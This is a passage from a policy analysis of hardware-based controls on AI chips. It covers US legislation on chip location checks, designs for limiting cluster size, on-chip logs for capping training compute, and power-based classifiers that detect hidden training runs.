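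Cost estimates are less settled than supporters imply. IAPS estimated that a software scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes to IAPS a later estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher total is small compared with the $5 billion to $7 billion worth of chips that the Action Fund says were smuggled in 2024. Nvidia's November announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but the industry's request for testing is still reasonable because nobody has published accuracy results for AI chips.

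The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, but reports differ on how it voted. Two legislative trackers, FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025), list a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Neither tracker lists a vote of the full House. The Senate has passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay rewards to whistleblowers but would not require location checks.

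Supporters then turned to Congress's annual defence bill. On 11 November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version already contained the Chip Security Act. Later that month, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described a related ban on chip exports as only a proposed Senate amendment and said the bill passed by the House had nothing comparable.

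By early December the two chambers' leaders had agreed to put the Act in the final bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who said that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December and that the text had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the bill, and both chambers still had to pass it. If the bill became law that month and kept the one-year deadline from the July 2025 draft, Commerce would have to impose the location requirement by December 2027.

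## What does a limit on cluster size need?

Limits on cluster size address a risk that location checks do not, because a chip can pass every location check and still be one of 100,000 training a single model. When BIS tightened its controls on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for hardware features that could limit the training of large models and said that chips with them might be exempt. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that a cap on fast links between chips could do this. Buyers whom the US government only partly trusts, for example in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, could then have fast chips for most uses but could not build a large training cluster with them.

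### Three meanings of cluster size

A rule may limit the number of chips that exchange data at high speed, their combined performance, or the bandwidth (data per second) leaving the group.

| What the rule limits | Values it must set | What chips must know |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Largest group; speed at which a link counts as fast | Every chip in the group |
| Combined performance | Highest aggregate TPP; speed at which a link counts as fast | Every chip in the group and its TPP |
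| Bandwidth leaving the group | Highest rate; whether it is a peak or an average, and over what period | Which chips are in the group, and how much data goes to any others |

A limit on the number of chips goes out of date as chips get faster. A cap of 1,000 chips would allow twice as much computing once chips doubled in speed. A cap of 16 million on aggregate TPP would allow 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example, or 500 chips twice as fast. An aggregate TPP cap also works for clusters that mix chip types. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained one model on two types of Google chip at once.

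According to Ansari, US Executive Order 14110, now revoked, required reporting of clusters with both more than $10^{20}$ operations per second and networking above 100 Gbit/s (billions of bits per second). A cluster would need 100,000 of the example chips to reach the performance threshold if regulators counted 16-bit operations, but only 50,000 if they counted 8-bit operations, which such chips typically perform twice as fast. TPP largely avoids this ambiguity because it multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. Links inside a cluster are much faster than 100 Gbit/s. For example, NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, carries 900 gigabytes a second on an H100, or 7,200 Gbit/s.

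### Preset groups

The simplest design is the fixed set, which Kulp and colleagues introduced in their RAND report. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a supplier assembles chips into a pod and authorises them in advance to exchange data at high speed only with each other. Connections out of the pod are slow. The chips test themselves for altered firmware or added chips, and shut down if they find either. CNAS calls the idea bandwidth bottlenecking and wants the exporter to be able to update the limits, so that one policy is not locked in for a whole generation of hardware.

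Each chip needs only a signed list of its partners:

```
when chip P asks to exchange data at high speed:
    if P.id is not in group_list:                refuse
    if P cannot prove that it holds P's key:     refuse
```

The issuer counts the members, or adds up their TPP, before signing the list, so the chip never has to count anything. Every member must hold the same list, and no chip may appear on two lists. If the issuer meets those conditions, fixed parameters are enough to limit either the number of chips or their combined performance.

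Limiting the bandwidth that leaves a preset group also takes only a stored value and a meter, but the meter's location affects how much bandwidth each chip can use. If a pod of 64 chips may send out 1 Gbit/s in total and each chip enforces an equal share, a chip can send only about 16 Mbit/s, even when the other 63 are sending nothing. One meter on the pod's outside connection would let any chip use the full allowance.

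Broken hardware is a bigger problem. Douillard and colleagues assumed in their failure simulations that each chip is interrupted once a year, a rate they call aggressive. At that rate, a pod of 1,000 chips would have an interruption about every nine hours. Not every interruption means a dead chip, but an owner who replaces a chip needs a new list. The issuer could sign a list with the new chip's ID in place of the old one, without changing the checking code. However, O'Gara and colleagues treat secure replacement as an open question, along with how large a pod should be and how much to limit its outside connection.

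### Encrypted cluster formation

A supplier can wire a pod at the factory, but most data centres assemble clusters from equipment made by several companies. No single component has information about the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management software can show an operator the full layout, but it is unclear whether a regulator could rely on it.

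Encryption offers a way to control membership without inspecting the wiring, because a chip that cannot decrypt the traffic cannot take part in the work. Petrie and Aarne propose this procedure for flexHEG, using a temporary secret called a session key to encrypt each chip's outgoing data:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which, giving each chip's ID.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the chips that its own chip will send to.
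3. It looks up the public keys of those chips.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives and can check whether it has permission to communicate with their senders.
7. It loads the keys it accepts into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

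In one of two versions of the lookup in step 3, the guarantee processor requests permission from an outside governance system. The system returns a certificate of approval and the recipients' public keys, and it can attach limits on bandwidth or time. A regulator running the system would know the layout of every cluster before work began. This version also requires less public-key encryption, the amount of which could become significant in a very large cluster.

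In the other version, the guarantee processor looks up the keys in a locally stored table. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, and Nvidia already offers something similar for checking attestations without an internet connection. Under a treaty, each party that monitored the manufacturing could publish its own table, and outsiders could compare them. A table of all genuine chips does not limit cluster size, but one that held only the keys of a single pod's members would work as a fixed set.

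Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, since AI chips often send the same data to many others. With a separate key for every pair, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need 499,500 keys instead of 1,000. Some network switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, so they would have to decrypt it. These switches would need their own flexHEG protection and would have to be members of the cluster.

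To estimate the cost, Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting a byte and protecting it against alteration takes about 75 operations. An H100 performs about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second, so for a link carrying $B$ bytes per second

$$\text{share of computing power} = \frac{75B}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}$$

The share is about 3 percent for NVLink traffic, at 900 gigabytes a second, and about 0.5 percent for PCIe, the slower connection to the wider network. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11 percent, but a cluster limit concerns only traffic between chips. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might be more efficient. The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe, although they add some delay. By April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that its Blackwell chips might be able to encrypt NVLink traffic but had published no details.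 If full encryption took too many resources, guarantee processors could authenticate a random sample of the traffic, which would give weaker assurance.

### Groups that change

Cloud companies regroup their chips as customers come and go, so a list fixed at the factory would not suit them. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap instead. Each chip checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and a regulator sets how many partners each chip may have. But a chip's count of its own partners does not show how large the cluster is.

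Suppose a rule limits clusters to two chips, and each guarantee processor enforces it by letting its chip send data to only one other. Chip A sends to B, and B sends to C. No chip has more than one recipient, so all three pass, yet they share one task. Counting senders as well as recipients would catch this case, because B would then have two partners. It would not work for larger limits. Under a limit of three, each chip could have two partners, so a chain of 1,000 chips would pass, since no chip in a chain has more than two neighbours.

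A fixed set does not have this problem, because C is not on the list that A and B share. When groups can change, the chips instead need an agreed record of who belongs to the group. One way to build it would be:

```
to form a group from a proposed list M:
    if size(M) > max_chips or total_TPP(M) > max_TPP:    refuse
    if this chip belongs to a group still in force:      refuse
    sign M, with its group number and expiry date
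    collect a valid signature from every chip in M
    if any signature is missing:                         refuse
    exchange session keys only with chips in M
```

In the example, a record listing A, B and C fails the size test. B can sign a record with A, but then cannot sign one with C until the first has ended. Each record has an expiry date because a chip that breaks down cannot signal that it has left, and without a date the other chips in its group could not join another.

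If flexHEG's key lookup uses an outside system to approve every connection, that system receives A's request to send to B and B's request to send to C, so it can work out that A, B and C form a cluster of three. If the lookup uses a local table, the chips have to keep a record of the cluster themselves. The declaration in step 1 could serve as that record if every chip received the same copy and signed it. Chips could also use the record to add up their work for a cap on training compute, or to show that a cluster was small enough for a treaty exemption.

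Groups that change therefore need a fixed protocol among the chips and some shared state, but not programmable logic. A regulator can revise `max_chips` or `max_TPP` by signing new values. The protocol would be harder to build than a licence check because it has to work across thousands of chips, some of which will fail while it is running.

### Training across distant sites

Cluster limits rely on the assumption that training a leading model needs fast links between all the chips. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, so a slow connection delays them all. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, reduces this traffic. It runs many training steps locally before the groups of chips synchronise, as *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) explains. Later versions, including one from 2025, lowered the peak traffic as well as the total.

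Douillard and colleagues tested a further version at Google in 2026. They trained a model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. The training ran at about the same speed as when all the groups were in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a large project would reserve more bandwidth in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives the speed of the links as 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

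Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with the new method also roughly matched ordinarily trained ones on tests of text and image understanding. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the new method did slightly worse than ordinary training after a short run and slightly better after one 50 times as long. This is some evidence that the method does not fall behind as training runs grow, but the model was small.

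Other groups have trained models over the public internet. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 volunteer machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. It performed competitively with models trained in single data centres, although the comparison did not control for differences in data and training recipe. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, produced a model with 10 billion parameters.

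None of these runs shows that developers can train a leading model this way. By the common rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token, training the *Agora* model took about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or roughly 1/390 of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold. The trend still matters for a rule meant to last for years. O'Gara and colleagues expect that, if such training becomes able to produce models of concern, it will weaken cluster limits and workload reports more than licences or location checks.

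For now, its main effect is to make a bandwidth limit hard to choose. Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth a model with 5 billion parameters would need to keep its chips computing 90 percent of the time:

| Simulated set-up | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| More demanding | 104 Gbit/s | 1.7 Gbit/s |
| Less demanding | 21 Gbit/s | 0.34 Gbit/s |

In both set-ups the new method needed about 60 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. A regulator who based the limit on ordinary training would therefore set it far too high for the new method. The right limit also depends on the size of the model, because the sites exchange its parameters, and on the number of sites. By the formula in the Google paper, going from two data centres to eight raises the bandwidth needed by 75 percent.

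A very low limit would burden lawful users. At 1 Gbit/s, a pod could still send plain text to hundreds of thousands of people at once, but copying a terabyte of data into it would take more than two hours. The chip can apply any limit that a regulator signs, and the limit is easy to update, but regulators would have to keep revising it as training methods improved. At some point, a limit that hampered training might also hamper ordinary work.

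### Ordinary networks and common ownership

Some rules might treat separate sites as one cluster, for instance by applying a single threshold to linked data centres. If an ordinary network connects the sites, a chip can measure how much data it sends out, but it cannot determine where the data ends up or what the recipient does with it. Encrypted cluster formation helps only with connections that the chips themselves set up.

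On-chip measurements cannot show whether two sites have the same owner. Two sites with 500 chips each would produce the same measurements whether one company owned both or two rivals owned one each. No on-chip test is adequate for either kind of rule.

Officials would need company registers, contracts and inspections instead. Cloud providers' records would help, but Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own business and that they leave out privately owned data centres. If officials concluded that two sites belonged together, they could sign shorter partner lists for the chips at both, or refuse to renew some of their licences.

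## What does a cap on training compute need?

A cap on training compute limits the total computation used to train one model, regardless of how many chips are used or how long they run, whereas a limit on cluster size restricts how fast a developer can train. EU and Californian law impose duties above a training-compute threshold but do not prohibit exceeding it.

### What the law counts

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training uses a very large body of text or other data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to how well its outputs score. Some of the data may be synthetic, meaning generated by an AI model.

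California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definition does not mention synthetic data. US Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for its reporting rule on models, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Most of the Californian duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and no chip can measure revenue.

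The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP, above which a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, usually counts as general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the lower figure on 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

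Under the guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward the $10^{25}$ threshold. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The annex on compute does not name reinforcement learning, but covers it by including anything that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. If a developer merges several models, the compute used for each one counts too.

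Some compute-intensive work is exempt. Providers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the training of a larger model whose outputs teach the new one, as in distillation. Recomputation, the common practice of calculating intermediate results twice to avoid storing them, is also exempt.

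Other proposals draw the line elsewhere. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also leaves out discarded versions or branches of a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count all of a project's compute, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The last exception depends on the developer's purpose, which a chip cannot observe.

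Nobody needs a special chip to comply with these laws. The Commission lets providers estimate their compute, for example from the number of chips $N$, the time in seconds $L$, the peak speed of each chip $H$ and the average share of that speed in use $U$:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 H100-hours. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50 percent utilisation, the formula gives about $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Estimates may be off by 30 percent, so a provider that reported $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ and crossed the threshold.

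Unlike TPP, the Commission's total counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, so a developer who switches to shorter numbers reaches the threshold sooner.

### Why counting on each chip is not enough

A chip could count its own operations, and that count would replace the guess about utilisation. But a single chip's count would not show a large training run. Together, 100,000 of the example chips could reach $10^{26}$ operations in less than 12 days by doing $10^{21}$ each.

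A regulator could divide the cap by the number of chips and allow each one $10^{21}$ operations. That rule would stop a chip that had spent 12 days serving users and trained nothing. It would also let a developer with a million chips put $10^{27}$ operations into one model. A developer with fewer chips could move the half-trained model to unused ones whenever the old ones had used up their allowance.

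A cap that relies on what developers declare can also be evaded. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says that 80 percent of a data centre is answering users and 20 percent is training, when the whole site is working on one training run. A cloud provider might notice this from the connections between machines. A developer who presented successive stages of one run as unrelated projects would be harder to catch.

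### A log that travels with the data

The count therefore has to follow the model from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this when the guarantee processor sits on the path of all data entering and leaving the chip:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then on again.
2. The guarantee processor generates a new session ID, a random label for this period of use, and sets the count beside it to zero.
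3. As the chip works, the guarantee processor adds the operations to that count, using performance counters, the code the chip runs or its power draw.
4. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its whole log in front of the data.
5. The receiving guarantee processor reads the log first. It adds any session IDs that are new to it and, for those it already has, keeps the higher of the two counts.

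The chip's total is the sum of all the entries. In code, with a cap added:

```
when the chip starts:
    my_id = new random session ID
    log = { my_id: 0 }

as the chip works:
    log[my_id] = log[my_id] + operations performed
    if sum(log) >= cap:  halt

when sending data:
    send log, then data

when data arrives with a log R:
    for each source s in R:
        log[s] = max(log[s], R[s])        (a missing entry counts as 0)
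```

Petrie and Aarne show why a single running total would not work. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back:

| Event | Log on A | Log on B | Running total on A | Running total on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
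| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |

The true figure is 3,000, but A's running total reaches 5,000 because A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, which B's total already includes. Keeping the larger of the two running totals would give the right answer here but fail when chips work in parallel. If A performed 2,000 FLOP and B separately performed 1,000 before sending A its result, the larger total would be 2,000, not the correct 3,000. With one entry per source, taking the higher count is safe because each count only rises, so the higher one already includes the lower.

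Owners can reset the log by cutting the power. This would defeat a licence meter, but it does little harm to a cap on training compute because it also erases the chip's memory. The risk comes from what the owner loads afterwards.

The log is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 for the count and one bit to mark the type of source, so a million chips need about 28 MB, close to the paper's estimate of roughly 30 MB. The count needs more than 8 bytes because a chip performing $10^{15}$ operations per second would overflow an 8-byte count in about five hours. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of the instructions run by 100,000 chips would grow by 1 GB every second.

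Sending the log is a greater burden than storing it. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 MB insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips usually exchange, and it adds only 3 percent to a 1 GB message. But a chip that sent 1,000 small messages a second would need 30 GB a second for the logs alone, nearly a third of the capacity of an 800 Gbit/s network link. They suggest that intermediate machines could shorten the log by summarising the counts of whole groups.

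Chips often keep computing while they send a message, so the log at the start of the message could be out of date by the end. The guarantee processor can add a margin to its own count before sending, then stop the transmission if the real count exceeds the padded count. The resulting error does not accumulate, because receivers never add two counts from the same source.

### Data from outside

Suppose a developer trains a model up to $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, saves it to an ordinary disk, restarts every chip and loads the model back as if it were training data. Unless the chips have a rule about outside data, every log will start again near zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

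An honest developer can save the model with a signed certificate that contains its log, and the chips can load the two together. Most other data, such as web pages or users' questions, has no such certificate. The guarantee processor can record a hash of it (a short digital fingerprint) and its size, and then accept it on one of three grounds:

- **Someone vouches for it.** An auditor signs a statement that data with this hash came from people, perhaps after checking a random sample.
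- **It is old.** An auditor, or a public blockchain, shows that the hash already existed a set time ago.
- **There is little of it.** The chips accept a small amount without explanation but keep adding it up.

Vouching would be difficult for text from the web. The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of its count because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. Auditors would have the same trouble. A delay avoids this problem, but it would hold up a lawful developer who wanted to fine-tune a model on last week's customer conversations.

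The allowance has to apply to the whole log. If each of 100,000 chips could accept 10 MB of unexplained data, together they could take in 1 TB, enough for a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. Entries for outside data travel with the log like the others, so the chips can total them. These entries are larger because each includes a 32-byte hash, and a million of them would take up more than 30 MB.

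A regulator would therefore have to set or maintain the following:

| Item | Kind | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Stored value | Total FLOP at which the chips halt |
| Delay | Stored value | How old unvouched data must be |
| Allowance | Stored value | How much data may enter with neither a voucher nor a delay |
| Sending margin | Stored value | How much a chip may compute while it sends |
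| Auditors' public keys | Signed list | Whose statements the chips accept |

How much protection does the delay give? Petrie and Aarne take a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP and a delay of three months. They calculate that a developer who wanted to reach $10^{27}$ would have to restart ten times, which would take at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays add up to 27 months. In general, for $n$ runs,

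$$\text{shortest time} = (n-1) \times \text{delay} + \text{computing time}$$

With 100,000 of the example chips, the computing would take nearly four months, bringing the total to about 31 months. With a million chips, it would take 12 days, and the total would be just over 27 months.

This calculation assumes that each run continues from the last, but a developer could do much of the work in parallel. Nine clusters could each spend $10^{26}$ FLOP generating synthetic data, and after a single three-month wait a tenth run could train on all of it. By the EU's definition that model would have taken $10^{27}$ FLOP, while the tenth run's log would show only $10^{26}$. The model might well be weaker than one trained for ten times as long, but the delay would no longer be the limiting factor. Requiring auditors to vouch for old data as well would close this route and would require far more auditing.

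### What the log overcounts and undercounts

The log records all the work that could have influenced a result, which differs from the legal definition in both directions:

| Work | Part of the EU total? | Part of the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, if the model keeps its certificate between sessions |
| Private synthetic data that the developer used | Yes | Yes, if it arrives with its log |
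| Private synthetic data that the developer discarded | Yes | No, if the chips that made it sent nothing on |
| Recomputation to save memory | No | Yes |
| Evaluations | No | Yes, if they run on the same chips without a restart |
| Training a reward model, or the larger model in distillation | No | Yes, if its outputs arrive with their log |
| Answering users | No | Yes, until the chips restart |

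Petrie and Aarne mention the discarded data in a footnote as a possible exception to the rule that the log captures everything relevant. If 100 chips each generated one sample and only the 10 with good samples sent them on, the log would miss 90 percent of that work, which the Commission counts. The log also misses work on chips without a guarantee processor, since its results arrive as outside data.

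Overcounting could be severe for a large cluster. If 100,000 of the example chips answered users for 30 days and then began training without a restart, their combined log would already show $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Restarting the chips before training fixes this. Ordinary use of a finished model can also count towards the cap. If a model took $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, the chips that load its certificate to serve it have $10^{25}$ FLOP left under a $10^{26}$ cap. A group of 64 chips would take about five years to use that up, but 100,000 chips exchanging data would take 28 hours.

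### Training compute as a measure of capability

Even a perfect count of training compute would only indirectly indicate what a model can do. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the proxy was reasonable when the EU drafted its law, because pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute and more compute reliably produced stronger models. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and extra training in reasoning, and regulators' totals often leave out the compute these methods use.

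A developer can also improve a model's answers without more training, by letting it work through a problem for longer during inference, the computing a model does when it answers a user. A model trained just under the cap could then outperform one trained just over it. A report on compute thresholds from the Commission's Joint Research Centre covers the growth of inference compute and alternatives to cumulative compute.

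Al Ramiah and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a pragmatic choice. Compute is measurable, developers need a great deal of it to train a leading model, and regulators can use it to act before a dangerous model exists. Tests of dangerous capabilities cover only dangers that someone has thought of. They concede that better training methods will make any fixed threshold obsolete, and propose that an expert panel revise it, using broad capability tests to see when developers can reach a given performance with less compute.

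This defence works better for a threshold that triggers scrutiny than for one that stops training. EU officials can designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. A chip that halts training at the cap leaves no room for these case-by-case judgements, though officials could sign a higher cap for a particular run. A low compute total also would not show that a model was harmless.

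The cap is easy to change on the chip. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a cap of $10^{26}$ would after three years allow a model that would once have taken $8 \times 10^{26}$. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to sign a cap one-eighth as high. The EU may soon revise its own compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, from an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that a review of the threshold is among this year's priorities.

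For distilled models, the log may serve the purpose of a cap better than the legal definition. If a developer spends $10^{26}$ FLOP on a large model and $10^{24}$ on distilling it into a smaller one, the EU total for the smaller model is $10^{24}$. A log that accompanied the larger model's outputs would record both amounts.

### How much logic the cap needs

The log can work with a fixed set of parameters, and a regulator can change any of them by signing a new value or list. The chips add, take the higher of two numbers and compare a sum with a cap. They must store much more data than under the earlier rules, since a licence needs one counter on one chip, while a cap may need up to a million entries on every chip. The design tolerates breakdowns because no step requires a report from the whole cluster.

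The log is still only a rough design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing checks for basic guarantees, such as a FLOP total, would take four person-years, and that designing a trustworthy guarantee processor to run them would take another 10 to 40.

A chip would need more than the log to enforce a cap on training compute as the EU defines it. It would have to tell whether it was training a model at all, and then recognise evaluations, recomputation and the training of reward models in order to subtract them. Owners would have a strong incentive to disguise ordinary training as one of these. A regulator could avoid the problem by capping all the compute in the log and setting the cap higher to leave room for exempt work. That would be simpler to enforce, but it would favour developers who did little testing, because evaluations would count towards the same cap as training.

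## What does a restriction on the type of workload need?

A restriction on the type of workload needs a way to tell whether a chip is training a model, because that determines whether the work is allowed. A cap on compute can avoid this by counting all the chip's work.

### Four restrictions

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a treaty proposal that would restrict or ban training above certain sizes but leave inference alone. Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Inference consists of forward passes, which run data through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an update, which makes those changes. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three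 times as much energy as inference on it.

Enforcing a ban on reinforcement learning would require distinguishing it from other training, which also includes forward passes, backward passes and updates. A chip generating the answers to be scored is doing ordinary inference, and the scoring may run on a server with no AI chip. The full loop of answering, scoring and updating runs across several machines, so it may not show up in any one chip's record.

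A rule might also forbid training above a certain size until the model has passed a safety test. IFP suggests that chips could block training past a compute threshold without a licence and attest that a model had passed an evaluation. A permitted run and a forbidden one could perform the same operations and differ only in whether a tester had signed a certificate.

Finally, chips might run only approved models. A chip then only has to identify the model it has loaded, which it can do from a hash of the parameters, and the type of computation is irrelevant.

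### Classifying usage patterns

A classifier can estimate the type of workload from readings such as power draw, without developers having to change anything or reveal their code. In April 2026, Ansari reported that classifiers had identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Four studies have since done so.

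Rahman and Tajdari read nine of a chip's built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They report 162 distinct workloads, but their table adds up to 149. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second.

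Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave the classifier examples only of the operator's declared work, not of AI training, and had it flag everything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre and looked for the pattern of training, which repeats about once a second.

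| Source of the signal | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's built-in measurements | 9 chip models, up to 8 chips at once | 98.2% accuracy over all runs, disguised ones included | 43–87% caught, for the hardest disguises the classifier had not met |
| Probe, with examples of training | One chip, 17 language models, 25 other workloads | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
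| Probe, with declared work only | One chip, one small model, 62 runs | At least 99.9% caught | At least 99.9% caught, for five disguises |
| Meter for a whole site | Simulated power data | At least 96% caught | At least 87% of runs caught within a day, for the best of eight disguises |

The results favour the inspectors, but not by enough to let a chip act on them alone. The 43 to 87 percent comes from a test in which the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. After Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their weakest figure to at least 98 percent with one extra rule. Their four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and in small-scale training the best disguise against the site-wide meter took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

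False alarms are a bigger obstacle to enforcement. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples that were not training. At that rate, about 3,000 of every 100,000 chips answering users would be wrongly flagged at any moment, so a rule that halted a chip at every flag would be unusable. Waiting for several flags in a row would help less than it does with location checks, because a classifier that mislabels a workload once is likely to do so again.

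Classifiers can also fail on new data from the same kind of chip. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every sample of processing users' prompts, a normal part of inference, as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

Kimpson's own method doesn't need examples of forbidden work, but it relies on good recordings of permitted work. One set of recordings teaches the classifier what to expect, and another sets the level at which it raises an alarm. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of both sets, the alarm sounded 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When idle recordings were only in the second set, the alarm level rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, and there were no alarms on declared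 work to reveal the mistake. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training workloads. Kimpson warns that easy test cases are not enough, since a faulty monitor can catch obvious training and still miss hidden training.

None of the four studies approached the scale of a leading training run, and none tried to distinguish reinforcement learning from other training. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters. The site-wide detector responds to any load with a similar rhythm, even if it isn't training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power readings to calculate an upper limit on hidden computation. It doesn't identify the type of computation, so it is more relevant to a cap on computation.

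The chip's requirements depend on where the readings come from. For readings from the chip's own sensors, Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: the owner must be unable to alter the readings, the chip must sign them in a way that prevents replay, and the monitoring software must be verifiably genuine. If inspectors use their own probe, they don't need to trust the chip, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require continuous on-site monitoring. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) instead proposes using timing and memory signals that remain observable without trusted firmware.

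An alarm from a classifier is best treated as a reason to investigate. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. Petrie and Aarne note that a wrongly accused developer may not want to reveal its real workload, and suggest that it could instead construct a harmless example that triggers the same false alarm.

### Declaring the operations

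The guarantee processor could require the developer to declare the workload instead of inferring it itself. Petrie and Aarne call this compute graph declaration. A compute graph records operations, such as multiplying two matrices or sending a block of data to another chip, and which results feed into which operations.

With a static declaration, the developer supplies the whole graph in advance, so the guarantee processor can examine it before any work starts. This suits workloads whose steps never depend on the data, such as a fixed number of inference steps on a simple model. It does not suit mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, chosen as the model runs. With a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor periodically checks the graph so far.

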